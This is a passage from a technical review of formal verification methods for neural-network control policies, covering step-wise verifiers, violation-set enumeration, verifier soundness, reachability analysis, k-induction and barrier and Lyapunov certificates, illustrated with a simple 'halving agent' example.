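Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The linear programming solver Gurobi solved three, and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two.

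Reluplex then checked ten realistic properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in about 110 hours, an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead.

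In July 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newer tool called Vibecheck settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Many of the proofs took only a few seconds. Some of the gain comes from hardware, because all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its units can switch between on and off within the input region than on its size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 38 of 60 queries about seven-layer classifiers that the organizers had chosen partly for difficulty.

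The ACAS Xu benchmark may now be too easy to show which tools suit trained agents. Marzari and colleagues find that many verifiers perform similarly on it but differ on policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and rejoining an aircraft formation. As the number of queries grows, tools based on linear relaxation outperform exact solvers, with α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaling best. The tests check only whether sensor noise can change a single action, so they are not evidence about closed-loop behavior. All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks with a few possible actions, so the results are not evidence about other architectures either.

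### Finding all the violating inputs

A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how often or where. Enumeration methods look for the full set of violating inputs, also called the preimage of the forbidden outputs. Developers can use this set to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

ProVe, by Corsi and colleagues, calculates a policy's violation rate by repeatedly splitting the input region into boxes. For each box, it calculates ranges for the network's outputs. If the ranges show that the policy always obeys the property or always breaks it, ProVe records the result. If the ranges overlap, so that neither is certain, it splits the box and checks each part. ProVe can process many boxes in parallel because they don't depend on each other. The violation rate is the total size of the violating boxes as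 a share of the whole input region.

Suppose the halving agent's action must be negative for every x between −0.1 and 1. Its action is −0.5x, so it breaks the rule whenever x is 0 or less. ProVe's approach first splits the region at 0.45 and finds that the upper half satisfies the rule. Two more splits clear everything above 0.0375. A fourth, at −0.03125, shows that every x below that point violates the rule and leaves one undecided box around 0. The violation rate is therefore between 6.25% and 12.5%. The exact value is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

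With one input, the boundary between obeying and breaking the rule is a point inside a single undecided box, but with more inputs it is a surface that may cross a huge number of boxes. Exact methods rely on the network being linear for each pattern of on and off units, so the inputs that break the rule form a collection of flat-sided pieces. Marzari and colleagues report that larger networks produce so many of these pieces that the computer runs out of memory.

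Exact enumeration is also #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In one of the competition's test sets, for example, the networks encode logical formulas, with one input for each true-or-false variable, and the counterexamples are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. Finding one counterexample shows that the formula has a solution, but listing them all amounts to counting the solutions, which is believed to be much harder.

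Approximate methods can overestimate or underestimate the set of inputs that violate a property. An outer approximation contains every violating input, so any input outside it is certified to obey the property. An inner approximation may miss some violating inputs, but every input it contains is a violation. PREMAP uses linear relaxation to compute both kinds. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also use sampled inputs, which is faster but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

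The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares them on four tasks. Each entry below gives the share of the unsafe region found, the error and the running time. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
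| Pole balancing | not reported | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | not reported | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Formation rejoining | not reported | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP is about 500 times as fast as the exact method but misses 9.2% of the unsafe region. Its error is still 0%, so "error" apparently counts only safe inputs that a method wrongly reports as unsafe. RF-ProVe takes 0.3 seconds, with slightly lower coverage and an error of 0.06%.

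These approximate regions are excellent for debugging, but they cannot be used to certify that the inputs outside them are safe. Those inputs include nearly a tenth of the unsafe ones on VCAS and nearly a quarter on pole balancing. The other three tasks have no exact result, so their coverage figures are presumably estimates too.

### Probabilistic bounds

Sampling can also speed up an ordinary step-wise check. Linear relaxation needs lower and upper limits, l and u, for every unit, and guaranteed limits tend to loosen with each layer. PT-LiRPA runs sampled inputs through the network, estimates tighter limits from the values the units take, and uses them to calculate linear bounds on the output. It can therefore pass properties that a worst-case relaxation leaves undecided.

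The drawback is that the bounds may fail for some inputs. If a network unit's highest value over 1,000 random inputs from the region is 3, we can be about 99.3% confident that at most 0.5% of the region produces a higher value. But this doesn't limit how much higher the value can be or establish what the policy does on those inputs.

Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA's result as a bound on the probability of an unsafe action within the region, and note that it does not assume a particular noise model. Randomized smoothing, a different probabilistic method, averages a network's output over added noise and requires a stated noise distribution. PT-LiRPA's guarantee is reasonable for ordinary sensor error, but much less reassuring if an attacker can search for inputs the samples missed.

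### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer on the main track that the organizers counted as incorrect, either because it was wrong or because it lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA each had one such answer, while NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 came from a single set of text-classification queries. Agate had the most, with 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a bug introduced just before the deadline. Three tools had incorrect answers even on ACAS Xu.

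These counts probably understate the number of unsound proofs. The correct answer to most queries is unknown, so the organizers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 queries about image classifiers, a tool called ACT reported that every property held, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but the people who proposed the set had removed most of the queries that had counterexamples. We can't tell from the score whether ACT is better at this type of network or unsound.

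Some test sets therefore contain answers known in advance. One consists of the logical formulas mentioned earlier, 50 with a solution and 50 without. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers on it. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the usual gradient search is unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and their tool gave one incorrect answer in 60.

An answer can also be correct without being a proof. SobolBox, another entry, samples the network and optimizes from the most promising points. If the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation, it reports "unsat", meaning that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. On ACAS Xu, it reported that 115 properties held and received no penalty. Readers cannot distinguish these answers from other tools' proofs by the verdicts alone.

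Rounding errors are another problem. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic was too slow. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT accounts for rounding, though its developers claim this only for calculations on a CPU, not a GPU.

Rounding affects counterexamples too. In earlier years, the competition accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the query to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overrides a proof only if it exactly satisfies the query when the organizers run the network with a fixed version of the software. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, that software also rounds numbers, so borderline cases could still give different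 results on other software. It is therefore sensible to rerun any counterexample on the software that will control the agent.

There is no equally simple test for a proof. Running a second verifier that works differently helps, because the two are less likely to share a bug. In the long term, the organizers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### When a correct verdict misleads

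A correct verdict can still give the wrong impression of an agent. The halving agent's closed loop is safe, yet the agent had a violation rate of about 9% for the rule that its action must be negative when x is between −0.1 and 1. Someone might have chosen −0.1 as the lower limit to allow for sensor error. But the rule is wrong when x is below 0, because a negative action there moves the agent away from the target, and the agent is right to violate it.

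If the agent always starts at a positive x, we can also disregard the violations at negative x, because halving a positive number never makes it negative and so the agent never reaches those states. A step-wise verifier cannot rule them out, because its query doesn't describe how the state changes.

A low violation rate can be just as misleading. For example, a policy could match the halving agent except that its action is +2 when 0.01 ≤ x < 0.02. Over the region from 0 to 1, this policy breaks the rule "the action must not be positive" for only 1% of inputs. Yet each step halves x, so a trajectory that starts anywhere between 0.02 and 1 must land in that band. The next action takes it past 2, which is unsafe, so the probability of failure from these starts is 100%. A ReLU network can't reproduce the policy's abrupt jumps exactly, but it can approximate them very closely.

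Katz and colleagues checked a questionable rule for ACAS Xu, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their verifier, Reluplex, found violations in 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may continue to advise turning even when the danger has passed. The researchers report that this behavior was later judged acceptable. The violations usefully revealed a gap between the rule and the intended behavior, but they did not show that the 35 networks were dangerous.

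Policies with memory make unreachable counterexamples more common. A recurrent network's action depends on the current observation and on an internal state built up from earlier ones, so checking a single decision requires specifying which internal states are possible. Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual approximations include internal states that no sequence of observations could produce, and a verifier may base its counterexample on one of them.

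Proofs have a similar limitation. Reluplex's proofs about encounters with an aircraft directly ahead rule out one obvious mistake, but they do not show that the two aircraft will miss each other. That depends on how fast the aircraft turn and what each network advises over the following seconds, so proving it would also require a model of the aircraft's motion.

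## Following the policy through a known environment for a limited time

With a model of the environment, a verifier can check where a policy's actions lead. Reachability analysis follows every possible trajectory from a given set of starting states, up to a fixed time called the horizon.

### From one set of states to the next

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
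2. Bound the actions that the policy could choose anywhere in that set, for example with the linear relaxation used for step-wise checks.
3. Use the environment model to bound the states that could follow.
4. Compare the new set with the specification, then return to step 2 with the new set until the horizon is reached.

A proof of safety requires that none of the sets overlap the unsafe states. A proof that the agent reaches a goal requires the whole set to lie inside the goal at some time, because an overlap would only show that some trajectories may have arrived.

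Most physical environments change continuously, but the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds each action until the next reading. Step 3 therefore has to bound the solutions of a differential equation over each interval, so that the analysis covers the states between readings.

Discrete actions cause another difficulty. If a set of states includes some where the agent would turn left and others where it would turn right, the verifier has to follow both actions, and the branches can multiply at every step.

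### How false alarms arise

Suppose a verifier applies this loop to the halving agent with plain intervals. The state x starts between −1 and 1, so the action a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next state x + a between −1.5 and 1.5. A second step gives actions between −0.75 and 0.75 and states between −2.25 and 2.25. This range of states overlaps the unsafe region, where |x| is 2 or more, so the verifier can't prove safety.

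The alarm is false, because the true sets are −0.5 to 0.5 after one step and −0.25 to 0.25 after two. Interval analysis treats x and a as if they varied independently, just as it does with units inside a network. A next state of 1.5 would require x = 1 and a = 0.5, but at x = 1 the agent always chooses −0.5.

Linear relaxation avoids the error. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Substituting these into the policy gives

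a ≤ −0.5x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 − 0.75x

The verifier adds x before maximizing, so the next state is at most 0.25 + 0.25x, which is never above 0.5. By symmetry it is never below −0.5. The same calculation for a second step gives −0.25 to 0.25, and both ranges are the true sets. As a bound on the action alone, 0.25 − 0.75x is worse than the interval, since it allows an action of 1 at x = −1. It works better in the closed loop because it keeps the link between x and a.

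Splitting the initial set is a poor substitute for that link. With intervals, each piece becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, although the true set halves in width. If we cut the initial range into 20 pieces of width 0.1, the false alarm still appears at step 10. Halving the width of the pieces delays it by only one or two steps.

Better methods lose precision more slowly but rarely avoid the problem entirely. For example, a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues applies linear relaxation to the whole feedback loop. According to Marzari and colleagues, its sets become more conservative as the horizon grows, and it has to split the state space to compensate.

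### What the main techniques keep track of

Verisig, introduced by Ivanov and colleagues in 2018, turns the network into part of the environment model. It applies to networks with the smooth activation function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), known as the sigmoid. If g(τ) = σ(τz), then g starts at 0.5 when τ = 0, reaches σ(z) when τ = 1, and obeys the differential equation

dg/dτ = z g(1 − g)

A solver for differential equations can therefore calculate the network's output the same way it calculates the robot's motion. Verisig represents the layers as successive modes of a hybrid system and holds the physical state fixed while the network runs. This translation also works for the closely related tanh function, but not for the halving agent's ReLU units.

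NNV uses star sets, each consisting of a center plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear inequalities that limit the coefficients. For the halving agent, the set is x = c, with c between −1 and 1. The ReLU units split this set at 0, and on both sides the action is −0.5c and the next state is 0.5c, so the result is exact. In larger networks, each unit that may be on or off can double the number of sets. NNV can therefore also compute over-approximations, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. For nonlinear environments, it uses CORA, another reachability tool.

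A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that bounds the approximation error. The polynomial tracks how quantities depend on each other, while the errors in the interval tend to build up over time. POLAR uses Taylor models for both the network and the environment. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the environment with linear bounds on the network, and JuliaReach combines such models with zonotopes.

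| Technique | Policies | Environment models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Sigmoid and tanh networks | Nonlinear and hybrid systems | Over-approximation of the reachable states |
| Star sets (NNV) | ReLU networks exactly, others approximately | Linear directly, nonlinear through CORA | Exact set or over-approximation |
| Taylor models (POLAR, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach) | ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks | Smooth nonlinear equations | Over-approximation |
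| Linear relaxation of the loop | Networks whose units have linear bounds | Linear equations, or nonlinear ones with linear bounds | Over-approximation, usually fast to compute |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Any policy that the solver can evaluate at each grid point | Nonlinear equations with few state variables | The starts from which failure is possible |

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. It describes the unsafe region with a function l(s) that is zero or negative exactly where state s is unsafe. For the halving agent, one such function is l(x) = 2 − |x|. Let V(s, t) be the lowest value of l that a trajectory from s could reach between time t and the end of the horizon at time 0. If V(s, −T) is zero or negative, the system could fail within time T of starting at s.

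When the environment also contains a disturbance d, the function V solves the equation

∂V/∂t + min(0, min over d of ∇V · f(s, π(s), d)) = 0, with V(s, 0) = l(s)

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The inner minimum selects the most harmful disturbance. The outer minimum ensures that a trajectory that enters the unsafe region counts as a failure even if it later leaves.

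The running example shows the same idea in separate steps. Suppose a disturbance d can shift each new state by up to 1.2 in either direction, so the next state is 0.5x + d. Failure within one step is possible if |x| is at least 1.6, because half of 1.6 plus 1.2 is 2. Failure within two steps is possible if |x| is at least 0.8, because the disturbance can move the state from 0.8 to 1.6 and then to 2. Failure within three steps is possible from every start. For starts between −1 and 1, we can certify the whole range for one step, the part with |x| below 0.8 for two steps, and nothing for three.

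In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) first work forwards from the initial set to calculate the reachable states. If these overlap the unsafe region, they work backwards from that region and remove the initial states that can lead to it, so that developers can still deploy the policy from the rest.

As written, Gupta and Hwang's definition of the backward set includes a state only if it leads to the target for every disturbance. This suits a goal that the agent must reach despite disturbances, but it is too narrow when the target is the unsafe region, because a sound safety analysis must include every start from which at least one disturbance causes failure. In the example, a start at 1.6 fails if d = 1.2 but not if d = 0, so the definition would leave it out of the dangerous set.

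Hamilton–Jacobi methods can represent sets of almost any shape, including sets with holes or dents, which boxes and zonotopes cannot represent. Their main weakness is the amount of computation they need. The standard solvers store V on a grid, and with 100 grid points per state variable, a system with four variables needs 10^8 points and one with 12 needs 10^24. The grid also makes the solution approximate, though a finer grid reduces the error.

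To handle more variables, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate V. Training adjusts the network until the equation nearly holds at sampled points, but the network can be wrong elsewhere, and a small error near V = 0 is enough to label a dangerous start as safe. The trained network is therefore only a candidate certificate until someone proves a bound on its error. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) similarly write that a method by Ganai and colleagues, which extends a Hamilton–Jacobi approach to random environments, achieves safety only approximately because it relies on learned estimates.

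### What current tools can solve

The best public comparison of closed-loop tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition with a category for neural network controllers. In the 2026 edition, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The organizers list undecided cases as "unknown" and do not report timeouts. In the table, "decisions" is the number of times the controller acts before the horizon.

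| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (decisions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | Proved by four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s (20) for safety, 5 s (10) for reaching a goal | Safety proved by three tools, goal by four |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | Proved by three |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | Of eight cases, three proved and five refuted |
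| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Proved by three, refuted by immrax |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) and 0.4 s (20) | First controller proved by two, second refuted by three |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | Refuted by three |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | Proved by three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Proved by two |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | Unknown |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s (30) | Standard controller proved by two, robust one by four |
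| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | Proved only for a smaller initial set |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The quadrotor has 12, far too many for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, yet CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the initial range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its width.

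Cart-pole has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so approximation errors can build up over about 500 steps. CORA succeeded after shrinking each variable's initial range to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set by volume.

No tool has verified the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. The initial set also leaves very little room for approximation, since the spacecraft may start at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proves the property in about seven seconds when the range of initial velocities is halved.

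Some results cover less than the full specification. In vertical collision avoidance, the aircraft should stay apart whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses, but the tools checked only two fixed rules, in which the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For three of the four initial climb rates, they found a violation under at least one of these rules, which is enough to refute the full property. For the fourth, they proved safety under both rules, but this doesn't cover a pilot who mixes the options.

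ARCH-COMP is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained that way, and many of the others learned to imitate an existing controller. None of the networks has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers. The set of solved problems is almost the same as in 2025. NNV, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, verified the single pendulum after splitting the initial set into 1,400 pieces.

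Results on the navigation benchmark suggest that how a controller is trained matters as much as the choice of verifier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) extends this idea by gradually lengthening the verified horizon during training. It reports policies that are safe for whole episodes in practice, but acknowledges that a finite-horizon guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant, which would cover unlimited time.

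### Whether the model covers the real system

Even a small change to the environment model can reverse a verdict. In the single pendulum benchmark, three tools assume that the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and all three prove the property. Immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously, and under that assumption it finds a trajectory that violates the property. The network and the equations of motion are the same in both cases. (Immrax's attitude control result may show the same effect, but the competition report lists it as refuted in one place and verified in another.)

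An error term can account for a model's inaccuracies, but its range must cover the actual errors and still be narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

Gupta and Hwang consider agents that learn their own model from data. The model is a neural network that predicts how the state will change after each action. The researchers train it on one part of the data and measure its errors on the rest, which gives a high-confidence bound on the error in each state variable. They then let the error take any value within those bounds at every moment, and apply reachability analysis to the learned model plus the error.

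The result is a worst-case proof only if the estimated bounds are correct. Gupta and Hwang assume that such bounds can be found and leave the estimation to existing techniques. Suppose someone tests the model x + a of the halving agent's environment only where |x| is at most 0.5, and finds errors of at most 0.1. With that bound, the sets from −1 to 1 shrink to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3, so the agent appears safe. If the wheels actually slip beyond 0.9 and add 1.6 to the next state, an agent that starts at 1 moves to 2.1 and fails. The calculation is correct but does not predict this failure, because the error bound is wrong in a region where the model was not tested.

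Ma and colleagues state the uncertainty explicitly using conformal prediction, a statistical method. Given 99 measured errors, for example, they would use the 95th smallest to bound the next error with 95% probability. The method works for any learned model and requires no assumption about the form of the real dynamics.

The probabilities of error add up over many steps. To be 95% sure of covering 50 steps by bounding each separately, each bound must hold with 99.9% probability, which takes at least 999 measurements. Ma and colleagues instead score each recorded trajectory by its largest weighted error and bound that score. They combine this bound with reachability analysis and a separate bound for the unknown distribution of starting states, so the final guarantee is probabilistic.

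The method still assumes that future errors will resemble the measured ones. If the policy changes after the measurements, it may visit different states, where the model is less accurate, so the errors need to be measured again.

Conformance testing checks a model against recordings of the real system. The tester starts the model and the system from the same state, applies the same actions to both and checks whether each measured state lies within the set that the model predicts. For example, with an error bound of 0.1, the model of the halving agent predicts that an agent starting at 1 will move to a state between 0.4 and 0.6. A measurement of 0.63 shows that the model does not cover the real system. The tester must raise the bound to at least 0.13 and repeat the proof, because the earlier proof no longer applies.

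Like other testing, this can refute a model but can't prove that it covers every case. It is most useful in the states and under the actions that the proof relies on, which can be read from the calculated reachable sets. Data collected under a different policy may miss those states and actions entirely.

Developers can continue the comparison after deployment. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) warns that reachability-based guarantees become unreliable if the assumed disturbances don't match the real ones. It describes a method that keeps checking the safety model against new measurements while the agent learns.

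## Proving safety and stability for unlimited time

Reachability analysis stops at a fixed horizon. To cover unlimited time, a verifier needs a fact about one step, or a few steps, that can be applied again and again without end. For the halving agent, one such fact is that any state with |x| below 2 moves to a state with |x| below 1. The agent starts between −1 and 1, so this fact applies at every step, and the agent can never reach an unsafe state.

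Mathematical induction can prove that a property holds for unlimited time by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The hard part is usually finding a property that every step preserves.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Both methods describe the closed loop with logical conditions. I(x) is true if x is an initial state, T(x, x′) if the loop can move from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) if x is a bad state.

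Bounded model checking looks for a failure among the first k states. A solver receives the query

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Any solution is a trajectory from an initial state to a bad one, so it refutes the property if T allows only transitions that can really occur. If there is no solution, the agent is safe for its first k states, but it may still fail later.

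k-induction adds a second query, which drops the initial condition:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

A solution to the second query consists of k good states in a row followed by a bad one. If neither query has a solution, the agent is safe forever, because the first result means that any bad state would have to come after at least k good ones, and the second result rules that out.

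For the halving agent, k = 1 is enough, but a verifier using plain intervals can't complete the proof. For x between −2 and 2, it bounds the action between −1 and 1 and the next state between −3 and 3. It therefore can't rule out a move from 1.9 to 2.8, which would need an action of 0.9, even though the agent always chooses −0.95 at 1.9. Raising k doesn't help, because the last good state could still be anywhere between −2 and 2.

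Linear relaxation restores the proof because it preserves the relationship between x and a. Splitting the range into four pieces of width 1 also works, since intervals then put every next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Splitting works better here than in reachability analysis because the verifier only has to analyze one step.

A larger k helps when the failed step starts from a state that the agent never visits. Suppose the halving agent starts between −0.5 and 0.5, no state has |x| above 2, and the bad states are those with |x| between 0.6 and 0.7. With k = 1, the second query has a solution, a move from 1.3 to 0.65, even though the agent never reaches 1.3. With k = 2, a solution must also include the state before 1.3. That state would be 2.6, which is above the limit of 2, so the proof succeeds.

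One could instead prove the stronger property that |x| never exceeds 0.5, for which k = 1 is enough. The states with |x| ≤ 0.5 form an invariant, a set that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

For liveness, let G(x) mean that x is a good state. Bounded model checking then looks for a loop without a good state. The k-induction query needs neither the loop nor the initial condition:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

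If this query has no solution, every run of k consecutive states contains a good one. This also rules out trajectories that avoid the good states forever without repeating a state, which bounded model checking cannot detect, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the model contains only the states between −1 and 1, which the halving agent never leaves. From any of them, the agent is within 0.1 of the target by its fifth state, so the query has no solution for k = 5.

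### Results for Aurora and Pensieve

The tool whiRL 1.0, by Eliyahu and colleagues, uses only bounded model checking. Its successor, whiRL 2.0, by Amir and colleagues, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction. It starts at k = 1 and raises k until it refutes the property, proves it or runs out of time. Both versions pass their queries to Marabou, a verifier that extends Reluplex.

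Aurora decides whether to raise, hold or lower the rate at which a computer sends data. Each input contains 30 numbers, three measurements for each of the last ten steps, so consecutive inputs share the measurements from nine steps. Encoding this overlap greatly reduces the number of sequences the solver has to consider. The original network uses tanh units, which Marabou doesn't support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLU units and retrained the network. They treat every possible input as an initial state, because a traffic controller should recover from any conditions.

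Pensieve chooses the resolution of each four-second chunk of streamed video. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left, which falls at every step, so no state can repeat and the search for loops cannot work. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore check whether bad behavior can last for a fixed number of steps.

| Controller | Property | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | No counterexample up to k = 10 | No separate proof in the paper |
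| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Counterexample at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 in a few seconds |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, the next action lowers the rate | Counterexample at k = 1 | Searches for the loss level at which it holds |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, the rate eventually falls | No counterexample up to k = 8, timeouts at 9 and 10 | Proved at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
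| Pensieve | In good conditions, the video does not stay at the lowest resolution | Counterexamples for every k from 2 to 8 | No new result |
| Pensieve | In poor conditions, the resolution does not stay high | No counterexample for k from 2 to 8 | Proved at k = 1 in about 20 minutes, under stated assumptions |

The fourth row best shows what k-induction adds. Bounded model checking took hours at k = 7 and 8, hit the 24-hour limit at k = 9, and proved nothing about longer runs. The later k-induction proof, at k = 5, establishes for unlimited time that while packet loss stays heavy, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five consecutive decisions.

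The second row contains a contradiction. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Repeating this loop gives runs of any length without a good state, so the k-induction query would have a solution for every k. Yet Amir and colleagues report no solution for k = 2, and list the property among those that whiRL 1.0 could not verify. They may have used a differently trained network, or the proof may concern the weaker property in the first row, which their conference talk lists separately. Until someone resolves this, it is safer not to rely on the claim that Aurora eventually raises its rate.

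Pensieve's counterexamples are videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest resolution, although the network's inputs show that a higher one was possible. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward function, which heavily penalizes interruptions in playback. They also checked both controllers during training and found that the properties that eventually held already held early on. Aurora's other properties failed throughout, so longer training is not a reliable fix.

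The Pensieve proof shows less than it seems to. It assumes that each chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. Amir and colleagues say that the resolution should decrease, but their formal property requires only that some lower resolution score above the highest one. With k = 1, the query contains a single state and no transition, so it is effectively a step-wise check.

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user chooses a property and the inputs or outputs to vary, and the tool uses binary search to find the limits at which the property starts to hold. For Aurora, it finds a bound on how sharply the network can cut its rate in excellent conditions. That is useful information about single decisions, but it isn't an invariant in the sense needed here, because it doesn't describe a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. Amir and colleagues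 themselves note that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Certificate functions provide an explicit invariant. A barrier function b proves safety if it satisfies three conditions:

1. b(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. b(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If b(x) ≤ 0, then b(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

The first and third conditions ensure that b is never positive along a trajectory, and the second then ensures that no trajectory can reach an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition can instead require that b never increase along a trajectory.

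For the halving agent, b(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 between −1 and 1, and at least 3 where |x| is 2 or more. If x² is at most 1, the next value of b is x²/4 − 1, which is at most −0.75.

Developers also use barrier functions to override unsafe actions at run time, and in random environments related functions bound the probability of failure.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It must be continuous, equal 0 at the target and be positive everywhere else in the region. It must also shrink by at least a fixed proportion κ at each step, where κ is greater than 0:

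V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so it tends to 0. If the trajectory also stays in a closed and bounded region, the state converges to the target. For the halving agent, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so κ = 0.75.

The same function can also prove safety. If the inequality holds at every state where V is below a fixed level ρ, those states form an invariant. With ρ = 4, this set is |x| < 2, which contains every starting state and no unsafe state. In general, both properties need to be checked.

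An agent that never moves (a = 0) shows the difference between the two certificates. The function x² − 1 is still a valid barrier function, so the agent is safe. But x² never decreases, and the agent never approaches the target.

Sometimes a policy is stable but the obvious function does not prove it. With different weights, the network in the running example becomes

a = −2.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(−x)

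A positive x now moves to −1.5x, and a negative x moves to 0.5|x|. From 1, the agent visits −1.5, 0.75, −1.125 and 0.5625. It converges, yet x² rises from 1 to 2.25 at the first step. A lopsided function works instead:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.6 ReLU(−x)

V falls from x to 0.9x when x is positive, and from 0.6|x| to 0.5|x| when x is negative. The states with V ≤ 1 run from about −1.67 to 1, so V also proves safety. V is a small ReLU network, which suggests that training could find such functions automatically.

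### Training a certificate and then checking it

The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train a network V, and often the policy too, to satisfy the inequalities at a finite set of states.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If there is one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

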